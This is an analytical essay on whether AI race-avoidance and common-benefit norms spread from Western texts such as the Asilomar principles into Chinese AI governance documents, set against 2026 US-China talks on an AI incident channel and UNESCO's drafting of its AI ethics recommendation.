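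During trade talks in Manhattan on 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that each country alert the other to AI incidents, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The two sides left chip controls out of the plan. China's commerce ministry said this round of negotiations included the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). By the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week, both governments had agreed to a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents.

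The two governments used different names for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House had said that the two leaders agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also used "AI". "Super intelligence" here, as in the American chip rule of that November, does not mean superintelligence in Asilomar's sense.

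Bessent described the plans more fully on 10 November. The two countries would exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and would try to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to keep competing for supremacy. The plan resembles Asilomar's clause 5, but with governments cooperating instead of teams. Exchanging test methods should also be safer than exchanging results, because methods reveal less about capabilities, and developers in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues take more risks when they learn about capabilities.

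A week later the channel still had no public rules. Neither government had announced who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even a well-run channel would be used only after something had gone wrong, so it could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack but would not make the accident less likely.

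Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced further chip restrictions. Trump told NBC that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent was more specific the next day. He first described an agreement that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later spoke only of "major" military operations. The narrower version would let machines decide on smaller attacks. Either version would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons, but without a joint text it is hard to tell which one Xi accepted.

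The two governments had promised to hold another round of the dialogue in November. By early December, neither seems to have announced that it took place, though officials may have met without publicity around the Shenzhen summit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Xue and Zeng at the Senate

On 30 April 2026, two weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public meeting on Capitol Hill about existential risks from AI. Two of the speakers, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, had helped write the 2019 texts, Xue as chair of the national expert committee and Zeng as lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles. They warned of the risks and made the case for cooperation. The other speakers were David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Max Tegmark, an organiser of Asilomar and a founder of the institute that published its principles.

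Xue told Sanders that international efforts so far were fragmented and not effective enough, according to the transcript in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (Tsinghua I-AIIG, 2026). He blamed uncertainty about the risks, governments moving more slowly than the technology, and geopolitics. He proposed that China and the United States work together on safety standards, safety technology and "protocols for emergencies". The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September is such a protocol, though nothing shows that they got the idea from him.

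Sanders asked how the two countries could cooperate despite their rivalry. Xue replied that people first had to change the "inaccurate narrative" that the United States and China were in an AI race. He said many leading companies were currently American or Chinese, but a disruptive innovation could put companies from elsewhere in the lead. He described the "ultimate race" as one among companies to provide better models and services while minimising the risks to society.

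Xue's argument doesn't quite support his conclusion. It is normal not to know who will win a race, and new entrants could add competitors, which makes the outcome more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Xue also describes the race among companies partly as he wishes it were. Companies do compete to offer better models, but whether they compete to reduce risks depends on regulators and customers.

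He may have had a practical purpose, however. If officials in each country believe the other is racing, they have a reason to hurry, which helps make the belief true. Denying the race in front of American politicians could weaken that belief. Xue didn't deny the rivalry itself, which he had once called "the big elephant in the room".

### Three claims about the race

Three positions on an AI race are easily confused. The norm in the Beijing AI Principles is that developers or states should avoid a race. Xue denies that one exists. A common complaint in Chinese official media is that a race, or something like it, does exist and that the other side is to blame.

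Three days before Xi's speech, the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* published a commentary under the byline Huan Yu Ping (2026) that accused "certain countries" of using governance to protect their competitive advantage. It contrasted "oil thinking", which treats data and computing power as scarce property, with a Chinese "water-flow thinking" that shares them. Xiao made a milder form of this complaint in the Tsinghua report, where she wrote that talk of "winning the AI race" dominated many policy discussions in the United States, but she also urged both countries to cooperate. American officials have their own version of the complaint; Bessent, for example, argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

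The denial is the easiest of the three to test, though the result depends on what "race" means. If it means that both governments want to lead, there is a race. China's 2017 plan aimed at a first-mover advantage, and Bessent spoke openly of supremacy. Lee said Chinese officials worried about depending on American technology and had therefore delayed purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, even though Chinese AI companies wanted them. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators also boasted that Washington had sought the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in the race.

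If "race" means that competition makes the rivals less careful, there is less evidence, but it still points to a race. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is almost exactly the trade-off that race avoidance is meant to prevent. Lee expected the Chinese government to pursue safety rules and faster deployment of AI agents at the same time, which is less clear evidence because a government can do both without becoming less careful.

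The complaint makes sense only if there is a race, or at least a hostile contest, so nobody can consistently combine it with a flat denial that one exists. It is partly justified, because American officials have restricted chips and talked of winning, but China's own plans and export controls make it hard to put all the blame on Washington. The complaint is also dangerous because it can be used to justify racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allowed that racing might make sense for a state whose rival was certain to race. An official who is convinced that the other side started the race and will never stop has accepted the main premise of the argument for joining it.

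Of the three, only the norm obligates whoever states it. The Beijing AI Principles stated it vaguely in 2019. The government's initiative and its Action Plan omit it, and the initiative's objections to exclusive groups and coercive measures are much closer to the complaint.

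## Did the norms spread from the West, and how far?

Among the main Chinese texts, only the Beijing AI Principles warn against racing, while nearly all promise some kind of common benefit. Any account of where the norms came from has to explain both facts.

| Text | Race clause | Common benefit | Harmony | Advanced AI | National sovereignty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, January 2017 | Teams cooperate to avoid cutting corners | Superintelligence for all humanity, not one state | No | Strict control of self-improving systems | No | None |
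| OpenAI Charter, April 2018 | OpenAI stops competing with a safe rival close to AGI | All humanity | No | Its main subject | No | None from outside |
| Baidu, Tencent and Megvii, 2018 to 2019 | No | Wide access to AI | Only Tencent's "symbiosis" | Mainly Tencent, on AGI | No | None from outside |
| Shanghai Initiative, September 2018 | None reported | None reported | None reported | Oversight of self-improvement and self-replication | None reported | Risk assessment, no reported penalties |
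| Beijing AI Principles, 25 May 2019 | Avoid "malicious AI race" | All mankind and the environment | Yes, with cooperation | Research on AGI and superintelligence | No | None |
| Draft Joint Pledge, 31 May 2019 | No | Shared "dividends" | No | Only loss of control | No | Ethics reviews, no penalties |
| National principles, June 2019 | No | Common well-being of humanity | Between humans and machines | "Increasingly advanced AI" | Respect for each country's practices | Accountability, no penalties |
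| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | No | Wellbeing of humanity | No | Only general human control | Explicit | None |

The table shows that publishers closer to the state addressed sovereignty more directly. The companies and Zeng's group did not mention it, the expert committee asked for respect for each country's practices, and the government used the word itself. The enforcement column is nearly empty for everyone, including the Western authors.

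### Four explanations

Western norms may have spread to China, which is diffusion. Chinese drafters may have reshaped those norms to fit local ideas, which is localisation. They may have faced the same problems as Western drafters and reached similar answers on their own. Or they may have chosen words that foreigners would recognise in order to gain influence over the debate, which is signalling. The evidence would look different under each explanation.

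| Explanation | Wording | Dates | Contacts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Close to the foreign text, including its unusual points | After the foreign text | Drafters had read it or met its authors | Few |
| Localisation | A foreign idea in local terms | After the foreign text | A local drafter with foreign contacts | Parts that do not fit local beliefs or interests |
| Independent response | Same problem, different words | Any order | None needed | Whatever is not a local problem |
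| Signalling | Terms familiar to foreigners, clearest in translation | When foreigners are paying attention | Efforts to reach foreign readers | Anything costly to the publisher |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same clause. The first three concern a norm's origin, while signalling concerns the reason for publishing it. A drafter could borrow a clause, adapt it and hope foreigners would notice it.

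### Translations, conferences and committees

Chinese readers could learn about race avoidance without knowing English. The Future of Life Institute's website links to a Chinese version of the Asilomar principles. The institute also offers a Chinese version of *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* (Conn, 2017), which discusses the neighbouring clause on cooperation among researchers.

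Brian Tse, who was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in early 2019, translated the Chinese version of the Charter on OpenAI's website. He rendered the race that OpenAI feared as *jilie de jingsai* (激烈的竞赛), "a fierce race", and its promise to stop competing as *tingzhi jingsai* (停止竞赛), "stop racing". Chinese readers of the Charter therefore saw the word for "race", which was missing from the heading of clause 5 in the Shanghai copy of the Asilomar principles. Tse also translated "value-aligned" as "in keeping with human values", so a rival would not have to share OpenAI's own values. The translation existed by 2020, when ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues praised it in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, but it may be later than the Beijing AI Principles.

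Personal contacts are better documented. Danit Gal, then at Peking University, attended a 14-person workshop on race avoidance in Tokyo in October 2017. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership of the Czech company GoodAI reported on the workshop and listed two dangers of a race: developers might neglect safety to finish sooner, and most people might not share in the benefits. This group thus treated race avoidance and the common good as parts of one problem, whereas the Beijing text covers them in separate principles.

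A much larger meeting took place in Puerto Rico in January 2019, four months before the Beijing text. It was a conference on beneficial AGI held by the Future of Life Institute, which had organised Asilomar. At least seven people based in mainland China took part, including Zeng, three people from Tencent and Tiejun Huang of Peking University, according to the institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) and the programme in Gronlund (2019), *Beneficial AGI 2019*.

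On the morning of 6 January Zeng debated possible paths to AGI with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. That afternoon Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge gave a talk called "AGI – Racing and cooperating". The participants also included Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who wrote the paper on cooperation between AI developers, and two of the three people who wrote *Racing to the Precipice*. Zeng therefore had a good opportunity to discuss the subject, though the programme does not show who attended which talk. The conference may have given him reasons to use the norm, but he already knew the Asilomar clause from his 2018 catalogue.

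Contact with these people was not enough to make someone adopt the norm. Tencent's Jason Si spoke on a panel about cooperation between companies an hour after the talk on racing, but Tencent's article for the World Economic Forum that May did not mention a race. Huang was on a panel about whether to build superintelligence at all, and he was secretary general of an alliance that was almost certainly the one that endorsed the Beijing text. He later sat with Zeng on the national expert committee, but its principles have no race clause.

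The Berggruen Institute's China Center in Beijing was another meeting place. Its director, Song Bing, spoke in Puerto Rico on whether governments could find shared goals. Zeng was a fellow of the center, and the institute lists him as a speaker at one of its workshops on AI and robotics. The center brought philosophers and scientists together, which may have helped Zeng connect AI with ideas about harmony, but no evidence links the center to a particular clause.

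The Cambridge workshop on cross-cultural trust cannot have been a source for the 2019 texts, because it took place on 11 and 12 July 2019, after both the Beijing and the national principles had appeared. Participants came from Cambridge and Bath, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Berggruen center and several universities in China and Japan. The workshop did help maintain the contacts. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* describes a series with Cambridge that continued until 2022, with Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh chairing the third meeting.

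Ideas from such meetings still had to pass through a domestic network before they could become policy. Qiao-Franco and Zhu (2022), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice*, studied Chinese policymaking as the work of a "community of practice", a group whose members learn by dealing with a common problem. They found a fairly stable group of people from government, academia and business, which government actors "cultivated and led". This fits the careers of Zeng and Huang, who discussed superintelligence in Puerto Rico in January and then helped write a more cautious text for a ministry in June. The study doesn't show that officials removed any particular clause. Still, a foreign idea needs official interest to become policy through such a network, even if many scientists have heard of it.

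### What the convergence studies can show

Several studies have found that AI principles around the world are much alike. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena made the best-known comparison in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019). They collected 84 documents by searching the web and following references between documents, then coded the contents by hand and grouped them under eleven principles, which did not include race avoidance. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47.

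The authors also found that documents using the same principle differed on what it meant, why it mattered and who should carry it out. Their study covered only texts in European languages, and their search ended in April 2019, a month before the Beijing AI Principles were published. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cited this study and Zeng's 2018 catalogue to support their claim that the Beijing text overlaps with others. The clauses on fairness and privacy do overlap, but neither study could have measured this because both collected their documents before the Beijing text came out.

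Common principles are also poor evidence of borrowing. Suppose that someone who copies a foreign list is certain to include a given clause, and that someone who writes independently includes it with probability *q*. Finding the clause then favours copying over independence by a factor of 1/*q*. If *q* for transparency is 73/84, or 0.87, the factor is only about 1.15. If only one independent list in twenty would mention racing, the factor for a race clause is 20. The one in twenty is illustrative, and the 0.87 is probably too high because some of the 84 documents contain material copied from others. But even with better figures, a rare clause would still be stronger evidence of copying than a common one.

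For the same reason, the Shanghai Initiative's pairing of self-improvement with self-replication is better evidence of borrowing than anything in the company codes. The Chinese wording of the Beijing race clause matters too. If it reads "malicious competition", as seems likely, an independent drafter could have taken the phrase from ordinary business language, and *q* is much higher.

A newer study, Younas (2025), *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, draws a bolder conclusion from Zeng's catalogue of more than 100 frameworks. It argues that cultures create AI ethics together through contact, instead of one culture exporting its values to the rest. Younas used an "interpretive reading" of the catalogue's keywords to identify ten shared themes, including fairness, privacy, collaboration and long-term responsibility. Most of these closely match topics that Zeng's group had chosen in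 2018, so they may partly reflect how the group organised the catalogue. Younas gives no counts for the themes and does not compare the documents' dates or trace who had read what. The claim that the convergence is "not accidental" may well be right, but testing it would take the kind of evidence that exists for Zeng and for the Shanghai clause.

Zeng told Science and Technology Daily (2024) that 95 percent of the topics in AI ethics guidelines were consistent across countries. That figure is plausible for topics, since almost every country has something to say about safety. But two countries can write about the same topic even if one wants an AI race and the other wants to prevent it.

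A good explanation for many of the shared topics is that China took them up independently, in response to its own problems. *Shaping AI's Future?*, a study of China's role in AI governance, reports that the Chinese company SenseNets leaked personal data on up to 2.56 million people. It also cites a Chinese survey in which nearly 80 percent of respondents were worried about data leaks. People in China had reason to care about privacy regardless of any meeting in California. The common-good norm also had Chinese roots, in the older formula of a community of common destiny.

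An independent response is a much less convincing explanation for the race clause. Some Chinese officials worried about an arms race, and developers facing the same payoffs can discover the same dilemma separately. But Zeng had read clause 5 and written about it five months before publishing his own race clause. He might have thought of the idea anyway, but the evidence doesn't favor that explanation.

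### How far race avoidance spread

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages in the life of a norm. First, people they called "norm entrepreneurs" persuade others to accept it, usually with the help of an organisation. Once a critical mass of states, rarely less than a third, has accepted it, many others follow in a "cascade", partly to be seen as respectable. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

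The Future of Life Institute closely fits the description of a norm entrepreneur. It wrote up the norm, collected signatures, had texts translated and invited people from other countries to its conferences. By 2019 the publishing of AI principles had become something like a cascade, though among companies and research bodies as well as states. The race clause was not part of that cascade. A group of scientists and institutes in China adopted a version of the clause, but no government body there did so afterwards.

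In November 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its ten principles include safety, fairness, privacy and human oversight, but none is about racing. By Finnemore and Sikkink's count, these principles had passed the tipping point, at least on paper, while race avoidance was still in the first stage. The plans that China and the United States discussed in autumn 2026 include some elements of race avoidance, but there is no evidence that the two governments were following either Asilomar or the Beijing text.

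Finnemore and Sikkink's theory of how norms spread was built on campaigns such as votes for women, where a government can adopt the norm whatever its neighbours do. Race avoidance is different because a country that holds back may end up worse off if its rival does not. A third of the world's states could endorse race avoidance without changing anything if the United States and China stayed out. Finnemore and Sikkink partly allowed for this, writing that some states are critical because the norm's purpose fails without them.

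### What the drafters kept and changed

Amitav Acharya, a scholar of international relations, argued in *How Ideas Spread* (2004) that accounts of diffusion focus too much on the people who export a norm. Local actors often do the most to spread it. They present the foreign idea in familiar terms, join it to an existing local norm ("grafting"), and remove the parts that do not fit ("pruning"). In the Southeast Asian cases he studied, governments accepted a European idea of security through dialogue after adapting it to their own informal style of diplomacy, but resisted proposals that would have weakened the rule against interfering in one another's affairs.

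The Beijing race clause looks much like the localization Acharya describes. The drafters combined the warning about a race with harmony and Zeng's "Optimizing Symbiosis", and left out Asilomar's references to teams and safety standards. They warned only against a "malicious" race, which avoided a conflict with the 2017 plan. Acharya expects the local actor to have credibility at home, and Zeng held a post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and sat on a ministry's committee.

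Zeng regarded his approach as distinct, rather than as a local version of someone else's. His 2020 slides set out several schools of thought about the purpose of AI. He listed the Future of Life Institute under "Beneficial AI" and made "Harmonious AI" a separate school, closer to a view centred on ecology or the cosmos than to one centred on humans. This is compatible with Acharya's view that borrowers often strengthen their own identity in the process. But it does mean that harmony was in the Beijing text partly because Zeng wanted to promote the idea for its own sake, and not only to present an imported clause in local terms.

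Localisation becomes impossible to disprove if every resemblance counts as adoption and every difference as adaptation. The theory needs evidence that the drafter knew of the foreign norm before changing it. Zeng's 2018 paper provides that evidence for the race clause, but there is none for the promise to benefit all mankind. The Shanghai experts' clause on self-improvement is an intermediate case, because the experts acknowledged foreign sources in 2019 without naming them.

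Localisation also does not explain every omission. The national principles may never have contained a race-avoidance clause for drafters to remove.

### Signalling and discourse power

*Shaping AI's Future?* connects Chinese AI principles with a wider change in foreign policy. Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, advised the country to keep a low profile and never claim leadership. After the financial crisis of 2008, many Chinese scholars argued that this advice was out of date and left China following rules that others had written. Under Xi Jinping, the government adopted a new motto, "striving for achievement", and tried to move from following norms to shaping them. AI was a promising place to start because it had no equivalent of the International Monetary Fund, where the rules are old and China joined late.

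The Chinese texts with official English versions were plainly meant partly for foreign readers. In his 2021 opinion piece, Zeng described harmony, sharing and openness as "China's vision". A wish to signal to foreign readers would also explain why the English version of the Beijing clause uses "race" where the Chinese probably uses "competition".

However, signalling does not easily explain who left out the clause against racing. Tencent had more to gain than most from a good reputation abroad, but it did not mention racing even when writing for foreigners. The government has never used the clause either, although by 2023 it was making a serious effort to win support for its ideas. If warning against racing were an easy way to gain discourse power, Chinese diplomats would surely have used it.

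A change of audience probably explains this. In 2019 Zeng was addressing researchers in places like Cambridge and Boston, many of whom were worried about a race to AGI. The government's 2023 initiative was directed largely at developing countries, which were not in that race and were more concerned about being left behind. Sovereignty and an equal right to develop AI were better messages for them. Chinese scholars had already made similar arguments. *Shaping AI's Future?* reports that Gao Qiqi, later a member of the national committee, argued in 2017 that China had a "special mission" to secure development rights in AI for poorer countries as well as itself.

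Even the common-good norm is now often used to criticize the United States. People's Daily Online (2026) quoted experts who called AI "a shared asset of humanity" in an article accusing American politicians and companies of smearing China's AI industry.

A signal can be sincere, but an unenforced clause is as easy for an insincere publisher to issue as for a sincere one. If both are equally likely to publish it, then by Bayes' rule its publication should not change a foreign reader's confidence in the publisher's sincerity. Foreigners could still learn from the Beijing text that people in China knew about the problem, but not whether those people would act on it when a rival was close behind.

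### Adopting the form without the practice

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the classic account of decoupling, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt certain structures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. A school or company that applied every such structure strictly would find that they conflicted with its daily tasks, so it keeps the structures separate from the work by stating its goals vaguely and avoiding close inspection.

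Most of the texts in the table set vague goals and provide for little inspection. Megvii's ethics committee, which may never have met in the form described to investors, is a clear example. The critics who raised this objection in 2019 were mostly writing about surveillance. According to TechNode (2019), Chinese domestic policy gave little weight to limiting the state's power over individuals.

Decoupling is harder to establish for the race clause, because that requires showing that conduct departed from the norm, and the Beijing clause did not define what would count as a breach. By Meyer and Rowan's reasoning, this vagueness is itself a sign of decoupling, but it may also have been necessary to get so many organizations to sign.

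Western AI principles were also decoupled from practice. Drafters in Beijing who looked abroad for a model found short lists of good intentions that nobody enforced. They adopted the short, unenforced list more fully than any of the clauses in it.

### The same words with different meanings

Even if China and the West used the same principles, they might mean different things by them. Qiao-Franco (2023) writes in *A community-of-practice approach to understanding Chinese policymaking on AI ethics* that privacy, fairness and inclusiveness resemble their Western counterparts but "embody different connotations and philosophical assumptions in Chinese culture". *Shaping AI’s Future?* gives the example of privacy rules, which in China bind mainly companies but in Europe also restrict the state. Counting the documents that mention privacy would not show this difference.

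ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that such differences exist but think people exaggerate them. Their paper draws on the July 2019 workshop and on published research, and two of its five authors, Zeng and Zhe Liu, worked in Beijing. They argue that misunderstanding damages trust between China and the West more than clashing values do. For example, Western commentators have often described China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen, when it was a collection of separate schemes. Chinese scholars at the workshop said that people in China tended to treat the United States as if it were the whole West.

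The paper's best example of misunderstanding causing mistrust is the English translation of the 2017 plan's goal for 2030, which changed "a primary" centre of AI innovation to "the world's primary" one. Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, then said that China planned to "dominate" the industries of AI by that date and that its government had said so. A translator's small change had come to be read as a declaration of intent, though the original plan did call for a first-mover advantage. The paper gives a series of such cases but no way to measure how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding and how much from real conflicts of interest. The authors acknowledged that they had left power politics largely to others.

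ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also argued that people can agree on a practical rule for different reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this an "overlapping consensus". Buddhists and Western liberals, for example, can both support human rights while disagreeing about the importance of the individual in the universe. Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology, objected that norms reached in this way may be too "thin" to have any content. They replied that a norm with several independent justifications should be sturdier than a norm with one.

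Both sides are partly right. A Confucian scientist who values harmony and a Californian engineer who fears extinction could both support a rule that nobody releases a powerful model before certain tests. Their different reasons would not matter, because the rule would require the same thing of both. "Avoid a malicious race" does not specify what either government must do, and each can take it to describe only the other's conduct. Wong's objection therefore applies to the Beijing clause, though it would not apply to a more specific successor.

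The paper cites the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement that countries reached without agreeing on fundamental ethics. This example is less encouraging than intended, because no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. The paper's other example, the American and Soviet experts who developed a common understanding of arms control during the Cold War, is closer to what Zeng and his foreign colleagues have been trying to do. The American and Soviet governments were ready to listen to their experts, but for most of the years after 2019 the AI researchers' governments were not.

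### "Harmony" at UNESCO

Influence can also spread outward from China. Zeng was one of the 24 experts UNESCO chose in 2020 to draft its recommendation on AI ethics, so that text is a good place to look for his ideas.

The May 2020 draft included "Living in harmony" among its basic values, and by September the heading was "Living in harmony and peace". After governments negotiated the text in 2021, the heading became "Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies", and the explanation below it now refers to care for the natural environment instead of harmony with it. Zeng had been promoting the word "harmony" since 2018, and it disappeared at the last stage before almost every country in the world adopted the text.

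The draft explained that every human being belongs to a greater whole, which is diminished when others are diminished. It is uncertain whether Zeng contributed this passage. It is almost exactly how the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu described ubuntu, and the group's chair, the philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, was South African. The contacts and dates fit either Zeng or ubuntu as the source, but the wording fits ubuntu better. Zeng compared the two ideas in his slides that November, so he may have welcomed a passage someone else wrote. The final text kept the idea of human interconnection but dropped the word with the stronger Chinese associations.

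It is also unclear why "harmony" was deleted. Some governments may have disliked the word because of its use in Chinese politics. Others may have found "just" more useful in a document meant to guide laws. The final text also calls for respect for national sovereignty in the use of data. China favours this, but so do many other countries that want control over foreign technology companies.

Chinese diplomatic language has had a few more modest successes abroad. Tse, who also translated OpenAI's promise into Chinese, called his talk at the Puerto Rico conference "Towards a global community of shared future in AGI". He was adapting an official phrase of Xi's for AI safety researchers, the people most concerned about racing. The phrase does not seem to have caught on among them.

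China has had more success with its argument that poorer countries should not be left behind. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capabilities, without a vote and with American support. Governments that disagreed about chips, surveillance and military AI could all support training and access, because none of them had to give up a lead in AI to do so.
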